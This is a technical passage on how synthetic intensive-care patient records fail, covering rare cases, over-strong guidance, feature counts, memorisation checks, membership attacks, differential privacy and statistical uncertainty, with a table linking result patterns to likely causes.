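A training loss is an average over patients. A course of illness that affects 1% of patients typically contributes about 1% of the loss, so a generator can leave it out with little increase in the loss. Some privacy filters are also designed to remove rare patients, as in MDClone's platform.

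When a generator omits a rare course of illness, the effect on AUROC can be too small to notice. Suppose 2% of deaths follow such a course, and a model trained on real patients ranks these deaths above 95% of survivors. A model trained on the synthetic records may rank the same patients no better than chance. The AUROC then falls by 0.02 × (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.009, which is well within an acceptance margin of 0.02. Sensitivity among patients at risk of the rare course would fall much further, so the tester should measure it separately.

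Deng and colleagues tried to make TarDiff favour the rarer outcome. In their MIMIC-III mortality model, the average gradient was about 16 times as large for patients who died as for survivors, so deaths already had a strong effect on the guidance. They added the synthetic patients to the real ones and measured the F1 score for deaths, which combines sensitivity with the share of predicted deaths that were correct.

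| Training data | F1, MIMIC-III | F1, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.056 | 0.013 |
| Real and TarDiff, guided by all patients | 0.108 | 0.018 |
| Real and TarDiff, guided by deaths only | 0.163 | 0.025 |

The F1 score on MIMIC-III nearly tripled, but from a very low base. About 8% of those patients died, so predicting death for every patient would give an F1 of 0.149. Guidance by deaths alone was the only method that beat this, and it did so only slightly. In eICU, where 10% died, predicting death for everyone would give 0.185, far above every model's score in the table. The models were probably using a risk threshold that almost no patient reached, and lowering it might have helped more than adding synthetic patients did.

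Training several generators is another option, because they are unlikely to miss exactly the same patients. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, trained 20 copies of CTGAN on the same real data from different random starts. They trained a prediction model on each synthetic dataset and averaged the 20 models' predictions. On records of COVID-19 patients, a model trained on a single synthetic dataset was less accurate than one trained on the real data for most under-represented groups. The averaged predictions were consistently more accurate for these groups than those of the model trained on real data.

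### Survivors and non-survivors too far apart

A generator can also make the link with the outcome too strong. This is a particular risk with classifier guidance, a common way to make a diffusion model produce patients with a chosen outcome. At each denoising step, a classifier estimates how likely the unfinished record is to have that outcome, and the generator shifts the record to make it more likely. If the generator already knows the outcome, the guidance counts the same evidence twice. In the ideal case, it samples from a distribution proportional to

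P(X|Y) × P(Y|X)^*w*

where *w* is the strength of the guidance. With *w* = 0, the records follow the correct distribution. The table shows what happens to the lactate cohort with *w* = 1 if the death rate stays at 10%.

| | Real | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate among patients who die | 60% | 90% |
| High lactate among survivors | 16% | 12% |
| Risk of death with high lactate | 30% | 46% |
| Risk of death with lower lactate | 5% | 1% |
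| AUROC of lactate | 0.72 | 0.89 |

A model trained on the guided patients still ranks patients with high lactate above those with low lactate, so its AUROC on real patients is 0.72 and the TSTR gap is zero. The reverse test shows the fault, because a model trained on real patients has an AUROC of 0.89 on the guided patients, giving a TRTS gap of −0.17. The synthetic-trained model's predicted risks are also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.5, because the guidance doubled the difference in log-odds between the two groups.

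The developer can reduce *w* until the TRTS gap and the calibration slope are acceptable on validation patients. If the data are already public, recalibrating on a few real patients can correct the slope. But conditioning on the outcome doesn't always make survivors and non-survivors too different. BioDiffusion also generates patients to match an outcome, and its near-chance scores suggest that the two groups were too similar or differed in the wrong ways.

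Overfitting can produce a similar exaggeration without any guidance. Van Breugel and colleagues trained a model on one part of a synthetic dataset and tested it on another, as a user without real data would have to. Averaged over five datasets, none of them from intensive care, the model scored 0.841 on synthetic records and 0.738 on real ones. The generator's mistakes appeared in both parts, so learning them raised the model's score on synthetic records. Testing on records from separately trained generators gave averages of 0.711 to 0.724, slightly below the score on real records but much closer to it.

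### Too many features

Every added feature gives the generator more relationships to learn. Ten features form 45 pairs, 20 form 190 and 83 form 3,403, before counting combinations of three or more.

In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) measured the effect with commercial language models. They gave OpenAI's o1 an example of eICU data and asked it to write synthetic patient records. They then trained boosted trees on 1,000 of these records to predict death in the unit, adding features in order of importance.

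| Features | AUROC on real patients | AUROC on other synthetic patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The last column helps to explain the failure. The 20-feature model did little better than guessing on both synthetic and real patients, so the synthetic data apparently contained almost no link between the features and death. If the model had done well on synthetic patients but badly on real ones, the language model would have generated a false link.

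With all 83 features, matching the real distributions more closely did not improve predictions. Lin and colleagues tried four ways of prompting o1. The average divergence between real and synthetic variables fell from 0.58 with the simplest prompt to 0.30 with the most elaborate, but the AUROC on real patients went from 0.54 to 0.51. The worst-matched important variables included bilirubin, creatinine and a measure of blood clotting, all of which help reveal organ failure. Current language models are far more capable than o1, so the drop in predictive performance may now occur at a higher number of features.

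The simplest remedy is to generate only the features the downstream model needs. With ten features, increasing the synthetic patients from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.92. The tester should still compare the result with a model trained on all the real features, because leaving features out may also discard signal.

Simplifying the data by sorting measurements into bins can also help. Shu and colleagues ran each generator twice on the same Duke visits, once with numerical measurements and once with binned ones. The AUROC gap of one diffusion generator, ScoEHR, fell from 0.155 to 0.004 with the binned data, so its difficulty was with the numerical values. TabDiff's gap stayed large in both formats, at 0.376 and 0.414.

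### Copies that pass the prediction tests

Memorisation is hard to detect with prediction tests because a copied training set has almost no TSTR gap, as the exact-copy control shows. It also passes checks of feature importance and calibration, and clinicians will find the patients realistic because they are real. The TRTS gap may hint at copying, because a real-trained model often does better on the patients it trained on than on new ones. If the generator copied those patients, the gap will be negative.

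The usual check for copying uses nearest-neighbour distance. The tester measures the distance from each synthetic record to the closest training record, then does the same for real records held out of training. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training set than the held-out records are. Many testers compare only the 5th percentile of the two sets of distances.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, found that datasets can pass this check and still reveal who was in the training data. They compared it with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record helped to train the generator. Their main attack has four steps:

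1. Collect other real records from the same population.
2. Train 1,000 generators on samples of these records, adding the target person's record to half of the samples.
3. Generate a dataset from each, and train a classifier to recognise which datasets came from a generator that saw the target.
4. Apply the classifier to the published synthetic data.

Yao and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 people from a US census dataset. Every synthetic dataset passed the distance check, but the attack had an AUROC of at least 0.6 for 200 of the people and at least 0.8 for 54, where guessing would score 0.5.

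Distance checks can miss a person who is exposed by a single rare value. Only one record in the census dataset listed the Netherlands as country of birth. When CTGAN had trained on that record, 92% of its synthetic datasets contained someone born in the Netherlands, and when it hadn't, none did. The synthetic people with this entry were not especially close to the real person in other ways, so the distance check found nothing. A rare diagnosis could expose an intensive-care patient in the same way, and it would hardly change the distance between two records that each have 960 other entries.

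Other attacks need fewer generators. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) describes some that look for synthetic records unusually close to the target. It also describes DOMIAS, which compares the distribution of the synthetic records with that of other real data. If synthetic records are much denser around one patient than real records are, the generator has probably memorised that patient.

A failed membership inference attack doesn't rule out a better one, and an average score can hide a few exposed patients. If an attacker could identify 1% of training patients with certainty and had to guess about the rest, the AUROC would be 0.505. Results are also hard to compare across studies. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, reviewed the membership tests of four generators and found four different methods. For example, HALO's test labels the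 closest half of the records as training patients and reports accuracy, while another discards the order of events before measuring distance.

The results for intensive-care time series are fairly reassuring. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* describes several attacks on four generators, including GHOSTS and HALO, trained on nine variables from 21,057 MIMIC-IV stays. The attacks were ineffective when the training set was large enough, even when the attacker had other real records from eICU.

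Giving a generator more information about real patients can increase the privacy risk. EHRDiB builds each synthetic visit from part of a real one. As the average share of real information rose from 20% to 50%, the AUROC of Shu and colleagues' membership attack rose from 0.516 to 0.598, but predictions did not steadily improve. Even at 20%, EHRDiB had smaller utility gaps on the ten diagnoses than any competitor, so supplying less real information reduces the risk here while preserving that advantage.

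### A random label as a test of memory

Stibbe and colleagues proposed a more direct test. They gave each MIMIC-IV patient a random label, A or B, called a canary, and added it to the end of the patient's record. The label has no relation to the patient's illness, so a generator can predict it only by remembering the patient. Each patient's score is

μ = 2π − 1

where π is the probability that the generator gives to the correct label when it has to choose between the two. A score of 1 means certainty about the right label, 0 means no preference, and −1 means certainty about the wrong one.

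A small language model was deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients. The average score was 0.969 for these patients and −0.002 for 28,560 patients the model had not seen. The model was often confident about the unseen patients too, but it was wrong about as often as it was right.

The same model could also reproduce medical histories. Stibbe and colleagues gave it part of a patient's record and had it generate the next 100 entries. As they supplied more of the record, its accuracy approached 100% for training patients but stayed low for unseen patients, so the model was not simply predicting common sequences of care.

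The experiment shows that the audit can detect severe memorisation, but the experiment doesn't measure how much a normally trained generator memorises. Stibbe and colleagues used only 1,000 patients to make overfitting easy, whereas the full training cohort would have had about 230,000. But some real projects have equally little data, such as Yang and colleagues' study of 874 ECMO patients. The audit also requires training a generator with the labels included, so someone who has received only the synthetic records can't run it.

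### The cost of privacy noise

Differential privacy limits memorisation by design, but how strongly depends on ε. With the ε of 0.5 that Hyland and colleagues used, one patient can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.65, apart from the small allowance δ. With the ε of 4 in the EHR-M-GAN study, the maximum factor is about 55, a much weaker guarantee. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* cites suggested values of ε between 0.01 and about 1.1.

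The protection comes from noise, which distorts results most in small groups. If a hospital publishes the number of deaths in a group and adds the standard amount of noise for an ε of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 deaths, whatever the group's size. Among 200 patients with high lactate, that is an error of 1.4 percentage points in the death rate. Among ten patients with a rare disease, it is 28 points. Training a private generator is more complicated, but it must also hide the effect of any one patient, and a small group's signal comes from only a few patients.

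Results from intensive care fit this only partly. In Hyland and colleagues' experiment, privacy protection lowered AUPRC most for the rarest event, high arterial pressure, but hardly at all for the second-rarest, fast breathing. In the EHR-M-GAN study, protection did little harm to performance, as one might expect with such a loose ε. These results concern rare events rather than rare groups of patients, so a hospital that plans to use privacy-protected data for a small group still needs to test that group separately.

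Training the same generator without privacy noise is the best way to tell whether the noise is causing a TSTR gap. If the gap shrinks as ε rises, the noise is at least partly responsible. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records* reports that, for its private version of TimeGAN on kidney patients, both the downstream model's AUROC and the realism of the records improved with a larger ε.

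Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy is worth the loss of usefulness in the records. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* argues that existing methods would only make the records less useful, since attacks already fail against generators with enough training patients. But those audits covered only known attacks, while differential privacy also protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The case for it is strongest when the training set is small or contains very unusual patients, which is also when it reduces the records' usefulness most.

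### A million patients from a thousand

A generator can produce a million synthetic patients from 1,000 real ones, but they add no new information about the population. If 100 of the 1,000 real patients died, the estimated death rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. A million synthetic patients would appear to reduce that margin to 0.06 points. If the true rate is 11%, the synthetic patients will reproduce the real sample's underestimate.

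Decruyenaere and colleagues tested a correction for this. With *n* real and *m* synthetic patients, it is

corrected standard error = usual standard error × √(1 + *m*/*n*)

For a million patients generated from 1,000, the factor is 31.6, which widens the margin from 0.06 points back to 1.9. With equal numbers of real and synthetic patients, the factor is 1.41.

The correction works for simple statistical generators but can fail badly for neural ones. Decruyenaere and colleagues treated 45,222 people from a census as the whole population. They repeatedly drew a sample of 5,000, generated 5,000 synthetic people and computed a 95% interval for the average age.

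| Generator | Intervals containing the true average | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Synthpop (a sequence of simple models) | 84% | 95% |
| CTGAN | 12% | 13% |

The formula assumes that errors shrink at the usual rate as the real sample grows, but CTGAN's errors shrink more slowly. This also leads to false discoveries, because a tiny chance difference between two treatments can look highly significant. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* and similar studies that compare regression effects would miss this problem if they checked the estimates but not their uncertainty.

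Training several generators gives a better idea of the uncertainty and can also improve predictions. Across van Breugel and colleagues' six datasets, the average AUROC on real data was 0.889 with a model trained on one synthetic dataset, 0.920 with models trained on five, and 0.929 with models trained on 20. Training on real data gave 0.927. Merging all 20 synthetic datasets before training gave only 0.912, so publishers should keep them separate.

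Even this approach can understate the uncertainty. All the generators learned from the same real patients, so differences between them don't reflect chance variation in which patients the hospital treated. Training each generator on a new bootstrap sample of these patients would include that source of error. Publishing more datasets also reveals more about the real patients, and with differential privacy the generators must share a single privacy budget. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* treats getting more precise statistical estimates as a separate use of synthetic data, with its own limits.

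### Matching patterns to causes

Several causes can act at once, so a matching row in this table shows only where to look first.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good realism scores but a large TSTR gap | The generator neglects the outcome | Compare each measurement between survivors and non-survivors |
| TSTR gap near zero, calibration slope well above 1 | The link with the outcome is too weak | Compare death rates at the same level of lactate or another strong predictor |
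| TSTR gap near zero, negative TRTS gap, slope well below 1 | Survivors and non-survivors are too distinct | Reduce the guidance and repeat both tests |
| Small AUROC gap, but low sensitivity in one group | Rare courses of illness are missing | Count the synthetic patients of that kind |
| Small TSTR gap, larger TRTS gap | Smoothing | Compare the spread of values and the deaths among stable-looking patients |
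| Flags for missing values help the real-trained model only | Lost measurement patterns | Compare measured and unmeasured patients |
| The gap grows as features are added | Too many features for the generator | Generate only the most important features |
| Almost no gap on any prediction test | Good data, or copied patients | Run membership attacks on unusual patients, and a canary audit if possible |
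| The gap shrinks as ε rises | Privacy noise | Compare small groups with and without the noise |
| Narrow intervals, but a retrained generator gives a different answer | False certainty | Train several generators on bootstrap samples of real patients |
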